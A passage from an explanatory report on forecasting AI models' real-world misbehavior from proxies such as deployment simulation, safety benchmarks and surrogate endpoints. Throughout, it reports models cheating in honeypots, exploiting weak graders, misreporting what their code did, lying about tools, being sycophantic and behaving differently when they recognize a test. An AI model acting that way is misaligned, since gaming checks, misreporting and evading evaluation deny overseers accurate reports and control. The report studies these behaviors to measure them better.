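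For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to a roughly constant bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. They consider large changes the most important ones to forecast.

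However, dividing the categories this way favors the simulation in the first group. Using the previous rate as the forecast means predicting no change, so the error is at least 1.5 in every category that changed by that much and below 1.5 in all the others. An unrelated forecast with moderate errors everywhere would also tend to be more accurate than the previous rate in the first group and less accurate in the second.

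A developer also can't use this division before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change. The only available signal is that the simulation forecasts a large change. In the GPT-5.4 data, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in four of them it predicted GPT-5.4's rate better than GPT-5.2's rate did (the author's calculation). It correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the rates of fabricated facts, harassment and calculator hacking would fall substantially, but all three rose.

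The simulation can also detect misbehavior that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. They call this evidence encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and a search of real conversations found none.

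That threshold follows from the sample size. A behavior that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in 700,000, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5 percent. Allowing for up to ten new behaviors raises the chance of missing at least one to 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the search finds every behavior that occurs at least ten times, an assumption the study does not test.

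### Nine lines fitted to three models each

The Challenging Prompts baseline shows that a correlation across very few models is weak evidence. Each of the nine lines that convert its scores into rates is based on only three models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The correlations and errors below were calculated for this report from the published, rounded rates.

| Category | Log-scale r on three models | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Actual rate | Its error | Simulation's error |
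|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.7 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Violence | 0.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 0.3 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 0.2 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
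| Extremism | undefined | 0.1 | 4.6 | over 30 | 3.5 |

Non-violent wrongdoing (helping with crimes that involve no direct physical violence) has a higher correlation than violence (graphic depictions of injury), about 0.7 against 0.5. But its forecast was off by a factor of 16, compared with only 1.1 for violence.

The large miss comes from extrapolation. The three earlier models had failed between 7.7 and 16.3 percent of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed none. Smoothing turned zero failures into a small positive score, which the fitted line converted into a rate. The forecast of 0.7 implies that this score was about 0.15 percent, about a fiftieth of the lowest score used in the fit. Because GPT-5.4 had no failures, its score depended only on the number of prompts. With half as many prompts and the same behavior, the forecast would have been about 1.7 times as high.

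The test or its grading may also have changed. The GPT-5.4 system card reports that GPT-5.1 failed 16.3 percent of these prompts and GPT-5.2 failed 7.7 percent. The GPT-5.5 system card, published seven weeks later, reports 1.0 and 0.7 percent for the same two models. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and that the tests vary somewhat. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement could therefore have come from a change in the test or grading, which no fitted line could correct for.

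The accurate forecast for violence isn't evidence that the test works either. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 failed the same share of prompts, 9.1 percent, but had production rates of 7.7 and 11.4. The fitted line was fairly flat, so it predicted a rate close to the average of past rates, which was accurate because the rate hardly changed. Simply using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of 1.2.

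Sexual content has the strongest correlation in the table, −0.99 before rounding, but it has the wrong sign. Among the three earlier models, those that failed the test more often produced less sexual content in actual use. GPT-5.4 failed more prompts than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that the rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2.

With three models, chance alone easily produces such correlations. If proxy and outcome were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would have an absolute value of at least 0.7 half the time. Significance at the 5 percent level would require at least 0.997, so even −0.99 is not significant. The errors in the table are also weak evidence about the test, because each comes from a single forecast. A 16-fold miss shows that such a line can fail badly, but one close forecast in another category doesn't show that the line is reliable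 there.

### The simulated environment and the changed traffic

A simulated forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model actually runs. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

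forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

The first factor measures the effect of the change in traffic, since its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both. If one factor is 0.5 and the other is 2, they cancel, so a forecast can be accurate despite two sizable errors.

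The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to that error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since addressed. The error should still count, because the developer had to make the forecast with the software it had.

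The decomposition requires the new model's own conversations, so a developer can't carry it out before release. But the same check on the previous model is possible in advance. The developer simulates the old model on its own conversations and compares the result with its known production rate. If the simulation reads low for the old model, it may well read low for the new one too, which suggests a simple correction:

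corrected forecast = old model's production rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

The paper includes the rates needed to try this for nine disallowed-content categories. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose actual rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. Over the nine categories, the median error falls from 1.5 to about 1.25 (the author's calculation). Four forecasts improve, four get worse and one stays the same. The correction looks promising, but nine categories are too few to establish that it works.

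OpenAI later used a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared two simulations, rather than a simulation and a production rate, to remove errors that affect both simulations. It also tested its environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behavior.

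Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and records of earlier tool responses, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

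Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, but better software can't remove them completely. For a typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's instructions after release. The actual rate of 63.4 for harassment covers two weeks in March 2026, and the same forecast might have looked better or worse in a different two-week period. Using the most recent conversations should help, since old public ones did worse in Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat results.

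The method also can't measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

A second blinded test would be better evidence of the method's accuracy than any further analysis of these 20 categories. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the release of GPT-5.6 it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the outcomes. It promised to prioritize such comparisons and meanwhile described its forecasts as "still highly correlated with production outcomes". OpenAI has continued to use the method, and according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

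## Proxies that fail when models are trained on them or recognize the test

Held-out models test a fitted line on data not used to fit it, but they are still past models. A line that predicted all of them well can be wrong about the next release if the relationship between the proxy and the outcome has changed. The two may have been correlated only because both depended on a common cause, such as general capability, and that may no longer be true. The developer may have trained the new model on the proxy, improving its score more than its behavior. Or the model may recognize the test and act differently in it than it does with users.

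### A common cause behind proxy and outcome

Suppose a developer uses a quiz on safety rules as a proxy for incidents per 100,000 replies. Quiz scores depend only on a model's general ability, while the incident rate depends only on how much safety training the model has had. Over the first five releases, ability and safety training rose together.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
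| Quiz score (proxy) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Amount of safety training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Incidents (outcome) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

For those five models, r is −1 and every leave-one-out forecast is exact. The line y = 12 − 0.2x forecasts no incidents for the sixth model, but that model has 6. It is the most able of the six but had less safety training than the two before it. The developer could not have foreseen this error from any split of the first five models, because ability and safety training increased together across them.

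A proxy that shares a common cause with incidents can still predict them as long as that cause keeps affecting both. If greater ability prevents some incidents, for instance by reducing factual mistakes, a capability test is a good proxy for those incidents.

When capability c is the only link between proxy x and outcome y, and the relations are linear, their correlation is the product of two others:

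r(x,y) = r(x,c) × r(y,c)

A proxy that correlates with capability at 0.9 and an outcome that correlates with it at −0.9 will therefore correlate with each other at −0.81, even if they have nothing else in common. A developer with a separate measure of capability can check for a further link using the partial correlation, which removes capability's share:

[r(x,y) − r(x,c) × r(y,c)] / √[(1 − r(x,c)²) × (1 − r(y,c)²)]

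The partial correlation here is zero, but results from small panels are rarely conclusive. With seven models, the usual 95 percent interval around a value of zero runs from −0.81 to 0.81.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, measured how closely safety benchmarks followed general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a safety benchmark as the result of safety work.

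The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71 percent of the variation, and its value for each model served as that model's capability score. They computed the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

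| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
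| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with 0.675, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. A stricter comparison is with the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the capability score itself. This is about √0.71 = 0.84, because the score captures 71 percent of the variance in the benchmarks that make it up. TruthfulQA, at 0.81, is hardly distinguishable from a capability test by this measure.

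The negative correlations matter at least as much for forecasting harm. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, so a developer who took general capability as a sign of safety would have ranked the models in roughly the wrong order on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behavioral tendencies may not, but they advise against relying on that distinction without measuring.

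The correlation between calibration and accuracy can depend on the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Across chat models, root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the Brier score, which people also use to measure calibration, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and that term can outweigh calibration error in comparisons between models.

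The study does not show which benchmarks predict harm in use, because it compared benchmarks with one another and had no data on rates of harm in production. A benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with capability might still forecast some incidents well. When choosing proxies, a general capability score is a useful baseline, because a safety benchmark adds nothing if that score predicts the outcome equally well.

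### Correlation, slope and newer models

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarized the results on the forum LessWrong. About half of the benchmarks they had examined correlated highly with capability, and they urged safety researchers to concentrate on problems that more capable models would not solve anyway. Two readers raised objections that apply to proxies generally.

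The commenter nostalgebraist asked why the paper spoke of both correlation and "slope". For a least-squares line, the two are tied together:

slope = r × (standard deviation of benchmark scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Suppose two safety benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but the standard deviation of scores across models is 15 points on one and 1 point on the other. A model one standard deviation more capable than average would be expected to score 13.5 points higher on the first and 0.9 points higher on the second, and only the larger gain is worth advertising. nostalgebraist concluded that the paper should either report the variance next to the correlation or use the slope alone, since safetywashing depends on how much a score rises with capability.

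In reply, adamk said the team had used correlation as a standard measure across benchmarks, and agreed that variance was a more natural way to describe the issue. If models of very different capability get nearly the same score, the effect of targeted safety work will usually stand out, although adamk added that this isn't always so. I think nostalgebraist made the stronger argument.

The commenter shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. The table of six models above shows this pattern. shash42 added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more safety-trained models, and that if future developers removed dangerous knowledge from their models, benchmarks of weapons knowledge would begin to correlate positively with capability.

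adamk accepted that the correlations describe a particular set of models and are no proof of cause, and defended them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models improve. adamk thought the method made most sense within one class of models, trained with the same mix of techniques.

The paper's base models allow a partial test of shash42's explanation, because they have not had the later training in which developers do most of their safety work. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.70 for base models and 0.81 for chat models. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.79 for MT-Bench, and −0.66 and −0.67 for sycophancy. With about 26 models in each group, chance could easily explain the differences. So extra safety training in newer models probably isn't the main reason for these three correlations, though it may explain others.

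shash42's broader warning, that a correlation belongs to the models someone happened to include, has held up well, as the shifting correlations in the 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks showed. adamk and colleagues had themselves noted that truthfulness followed scale less closely among weaker models, and thought sycophancy might change in the same way.

### Training on the proxy

If a proxy correlates with deployment risk because the two share a common cause, that correlation can break down by accident. Training on the proxy also breaks it, because the developer is then changing the score directly.

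For proxy B in the opening panel, the line fitted to all seven models was y = −5.5 + 2.875x, which predicts 8.9 incidents for a model that scores 5 and 0.3 for one that scores 2. The seventh model scored 5 and had 10 incidents. If the developer trained it until it scored 2, but only a fifth of the predicted improvement carried over to real conversations, incidents would fall by 1.7 to 8.3, while the line would predict 0.3.

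Medicine has a much better documented case. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra beats in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) set out to confirm this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the proxy had already improved in every patient in the comparison.

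Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, gave the results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

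The death rate was 2.4 times as high among patients on the drugs, and the investigators had stopped this part of the trial early. Yet among patients not treated for extra beats, those with more of them did die more often, and any held-out test on such patients would have confirmed that correlation. The drugs removed the extra beats but apparently also provoked fatal rhythms in damaged hearts, and no data on untreated patients could have shown that.

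### When a correlate can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually list his criteria as four conditions.

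1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment.

With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the fourth condition is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where f is the probability distribution of the outcome given what stands after the bar. Correlation and held-out error on past models provide evidence only about the third condition. CAST's drugs failed the fourth. If deaths had depended on extra beats alone, the treated patients, who had far fewer of them, should have died less often.

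For an AI developer, the treatment is training on the proxy. The fourth condition then requires that two models with the same score misbehave equally often in use, even if one reached that score through training on the test. A developer can check this, at least roughly, by comparing a few trained and untrained models with similar scores. But the developer has to show that there is no difference, and a comparison of so few models will seldom have the statistical power to detect one. A result for one training method also may not hold for another. Finally, the criteria cover whether there is an effect, but not how large an improvement in the score must be to predict a benefit. Medical researchers call that minimum improvement the surrogate threshold effect.

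Fleming and DeMets (1996) wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They described several ways a surrogate can fail, and most have a counterpart in AI.

The surrogate may not lie on the causal path to the outcome. Scores on the quiz on safety rules, for example, rise with ability. The harm may also have several causes, and the treatment may act only on the one that passes through the surrogate. A model trained to refuse the particular phrasings in a jailbreak test may still comply with other phrasings. A treatment can also work by a route that the surrogate misses, so a developer might discard useful safety training because the score didn't change. The treatment may also have effects of its own, as in CAST. Training against visible deception, for instance, could teach a model to deceive less visibly.

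Sodium fluoride, another of their examples, increased bone density in women with osteoporosis but did not reduce spinal fractures and was followed by more fractures elsewhere. Bone density predicts fractures well in people who haven't taken the drug.

A proxy does not always fail when models are trained on it. In a post on models that work for long periods without supervision, OpenAI describes pausing the internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents. The company built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that improving the model's performance on them also made it behave more safely in production. A plausible reason is that evaluations based on real incidents resemble the situations in which the harm occurs, so there are fewer ways to improve the score without improving the behavior. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's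 alignment training in the same period, which makes it hard to attribute the safer behavior to any one change.

A developer can reserve part of a test and never train on it. If the score improves on the training part but not on the reserved part, the model has learned the test items. If both improve, the training has at least generalized to unseen items of the same kind, but the reserved items are still a proxy. In CAST, a second recording of the patients' heartbeats would have looked as good as the first, even though the drugs increased deaths.

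### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues list it as one reason traditional evaluations may not correlate well with behavior in deployment, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Models may behave better when they think someone is watching. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehavior increased when researchers removed a model's recognition of an evaluation from its reasoning. A test of that model would make it look safer than it is.

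OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, using long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in evaluation than in production, so the evaluations made them look less safe than they were. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

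An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was supposedly testing shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would heed in ordinary work. Differences in difficulty could still explain some of the gap, because the production decisions were comparable but not identical to the test cases.

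*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B, on FORTRESS, a set of prompts for testing safeguards. The model sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher, depending on the condition, when it thought the user was testing its ability. A single rate for how often a model notices it is being tested would combine these two opposite tendencies.

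### One added line

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much the effect can differ between two versions of the same product. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in a honeypot, an artificial task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an added line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

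| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. A rank correlation would not register this difference, because the order of the two models is the same either way. But a developer who knew only Fable 5.2's 7 percent rate with the line might estimate its rate without the line by adding the four-point gap observed in Fable 5.1. The estimate would be 11 percent, about a third of the actual rate.

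The added line also hints at the objective by mentioning that the benchmark measures behavior, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing an evaluation had no significant effect. Fable 5.2 may have inferred something from that hint that Fable 5.1 did not.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, on which Fable 5.2 was already known to cheat, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier experiments. The rate without the line isn't a production rate either, since a model may suspect a honeypot without being told.

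The same post also describes a larger set of honeypots, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30 percent. But in some of those runs Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code used, so the grader's correct verdicts of cheating at first looked like errors. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the honeypots exaggerate the difference between the two models. Either training on similar honeypots or recognizing them as tests could produce this pattern, and a developer couldn't tell which had happened from the scores alone.

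### Equal gaps and varying gaps

The damage from a gap between evaluation and production depends on whether the gap is the same for every model. In this invented panel, six models make safety-critical decisions, and the outcome is the percentage they get wrong in production. As in OpenAI's comparison, the models do worse in evaluation than in production, by an average of 6 points on each of the two evaluations.

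| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in production | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Failures in evaluation, equal gap | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Failures in evaluation, varying gap | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 21 | 16 |

A model's evaluation score x is its production failure rate t plus a gap g. If g is the same for every model, it leaves the correlation r unchanged, and the intercept of a fitted line absorbs it. Here g is 6 points, so the fitted line is y = x − 6, which forecasts every left-out model's production failure rate exactly. A developer who used the raw score as the forecast would be wrong by 6 points each time.

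A varying gap adds scatter that the line can't remove. If the gaps are unrelated to the production rates, as they are in this panel, the sum of products in the numerator of r stays at 70, while the sum of squares for the scores grows from 70 to 70 + 86 = 156. The correlation falls to

r = 70 / √(156 × 70) = 0.67

In general, with s for the standard deviations, a gap of this kind multiplies the correlation by √[s_t² / (s_t² + s_g²)].

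| | Equal gap | Varying gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Error of the raw score as a forecast | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Leave-one-out error (average-outcome baseline: 4.1) | 0 | 3.4 |

A varying gap worsens both correlation and held-out prediction error, so a developer using either one would at least see that the proxy had become weak. If the models that misbehave most also hide it best, both can worsen further, and the correlation may even change sign.

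A gap that changes only with the next model is worse, because neither correlation nor held-out prediction error can be used to detect the change beforehand. Suppose the developer uses the equal-gap evaluation, which has predicted perfectly so far, and releases a seventh model. It fails 12 percent of the time in production, like the sixth, but only 9 percent of the time in the evaluation, because it identifies what is being tested. The line forecasts a production failure rate of 3 percent. Because the line has a slope of 1, the forecast error of 9 percentage points equals the change in the gap, from +6 to −3.

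The gap may be changing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator inspects a model's internal activity and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped its behavior. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behavior. Without one, nobody can correct a forecast for it. Even the direction is hard to guess, because the models in these studies responded so differently.

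### Measuring and narrowing the gap

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses three remedies: making tests resemble deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppression looks the riskiest if developers treat awareness as a single quantity, since removing the belief that a test concerns safety has a different effect from removing the belief that it concerns ability.

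OpenAI uses deployment simulation to make its tests resemble deployment. GPT-5.4 could not reliably tell the best simulated sessions from real ones, but a later model may detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed, so the developer has to repeat the check for each release.

Developers can also measure the gap. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track it directly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents static evaluations alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment. For models already in use, a developer can compare evaluation results with production behavior. Before a release, the closest substitute is to run the same test under several descriptions of its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A score that barely changes is some evidence that the model's gap is small. If the score varies as much as Fable 5.2's did, the developer should treat the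 forecast as a range that covers all the versions, and expect the true rate to fall outside it some of the time.

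## Matching the criterion to the decision

Even when a forecast is given as a range, the developer has to make a decision from it, and should compare proxies on the errors that would change that decision.

### Choosing between candidates

For choosing between candidate models, the relevant measure is how often the proxy puts two of them in the right order. If p is the share of all pairs ordered correctly and there are no ties, Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, equals 2p − 1. In the WildChat test by Williams and colleagues, the proxy ordered 63.9 percent of the comparisons correctly, which corresponds to a tau of only 0.28. Yet for most categories, its forecasts were on average within a factor of three of the production rate.

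The developer should count only pairs that resemble the real choice, because models released years apart are easy to put in order.

Rank agreement also doesn't measure how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. If a proxy swaps the two safest of three candidates, its Spearman correlation is 0.5 whatever their incident rates are. With rates of 10, 11 and 80 per 100,000 replies, the developer releases a model that causes one more incident per 100,000 replies than the safest candidate, but with rates of 10, 70 and 80, it causes 60 more. Rank agreement is therefore more useful alongside the average gap between the incident rate of the model the proxy picked and the lowest rate among the candidates.

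### Planning for a rate

A developer forecasting a rate should use the proxy with the smallest held-out error, provided it beats the baseline. The best single number to use then depends on what the developer is planning.

Suppose a proxy forecasts 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, and its held-out errors on a log10 scale are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 (a factor of two). The forecast is then the median, so the actual rate is equally likely to be above or below 10. The average is about 12.7, because a rate twice the forecast is 10 incidents above it, while a rate half the forecast is only 5 below. A developer who plans for total incidents over many releases should use the average.

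A response team may need more capacity than that. If each incident the team can't handle costs four times as much as each unused unit of capacity, the cheapest plan has an 80 percent chance of covering every incident. That means capacity for 10 × 10^(0.84 × 0.3), or about 18 incidents per 100,000 replies.

### A release limit of 20 incidents

With a release limit, the only harmful errors are those that put a model on the wrong side. Suppose the limit is 20 incidents per 100,000 replies and the developer accepts at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. With the same errors as before, 95 percent of outcomes fall below the forecast multiplied by

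10^(1.645 × 0.3) = 3.1

The forecast must therefore be below 20/3.1, or about 6.4.

The 5 percent threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a model that exceeds the limit is c times as bad as holding back a model that meets it, the developer does better on average by holding a model back whenever its probability of exceeding the limit is above 1/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a wrong hold | Acceptable chance of exceeding the limit | Highest forecast that passes |
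|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | 11.2 |
| 19 | 5% | 6.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 4.0 |

These figures assume that the developer knows the standard deviation. If the developer has to estimate both the standard deviation of 0.3 and the bias from the same seven held-out errors, the 95 percent margin grows to a factor of 4.2 and the bar falls to 4.8.

The normality assumption is a bigger problem. Williams and colleagues underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, an error of 4.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.3. A normal distribution would produce an underestimate that large about once in 200,000 forecasts, but it occurred once in 20. If the other 19 errors had a root-mean-square of 0.3, including this one would raise the root-mean-square to 0.42 and lower the threshold to 4.1. Calculator hacking would still pass, because its forecast was 1.7.

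A developer who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can use the largest past underestimate as the margin. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank when added to the 20 past errors, the chance that it exceeds them all is 1/21, just under 5 percent. Here the margin would be the 21-fold miss, so the forecast would have to be below 0.95. None of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was that low.

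Applying the limit of 20 separately to each category in Williams and colleagues' table roughly tests both bars. No developer would use the same limit for fabricated facts and help with violence, but the counts show the trade-off. Ten of the 20 actual rates were above the limit.

| Forecast must be below | Simulation: wrong passes | Simulation: wrong holds | Previous rate: wrong passes | Previous rate: wrong holds |
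|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

For the simulation, the lower bar is better if a wrong pass is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong hold. But the previous model's rate then does better than the simulation at the lower bar, because it doesn't pass calculator hacking. Some large errors didn't change the decision. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 and the actual figure was 322, about 2.5 times as high, but both are far above the limit. A developer with a limit should count wrong passes and wrong holds, weighted by how bad each is, rather than rely on an average error that includes misses far from the limit.

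### How large a change in the proxy means anything

Developers also have to judge whether a change, such as a new training method that lowers a proxy score from 12 to 9, will mean fewer incidents for users. Medical researchers face the same question when a drug improves a surrogate endpoint, and many used to answer it with R², the squared correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true outcome. R² is hard to interpret, so *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of the same name, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome.

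To find the threshold, researchers plot each past trial as one point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical. They fit a line and draw the band in which 95 percent of new trials should fall. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the lower edge of the band rises above zero benefit.

Blood pressure is a well-known surrogate for stroke. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, analyzed 18 randomized trials and found that a drug must lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mmHg more than placebo before one can predict fewer strokes. The R² was 0.41, which on its own would leave a doctor unsure whether to trust the surrogate. They found no such threshold for deaths from cardiovascular disease or from any cause.

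Each point records what happened when someone deliberately changed the surrogate. This gives the method an advantage over correlations among untreated patients, which misled doctors before CAST.

A threshold can still give false confidence. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* (Lux, Böhme and colleagues, 2019) examines the time until breast cancer progressed or the patient died as a surrogate for survival. Across 16 trials the correlation was 0.72, which German assessors' rules treat as inconclusive. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.60, so a trial's whole confidence interval for the rate of progression or death had to be below 60 percent of the control group's rate. Only one of the 16 trials met this condition, with a ratio of 0.45, and its gain in survival was not statistically significant.

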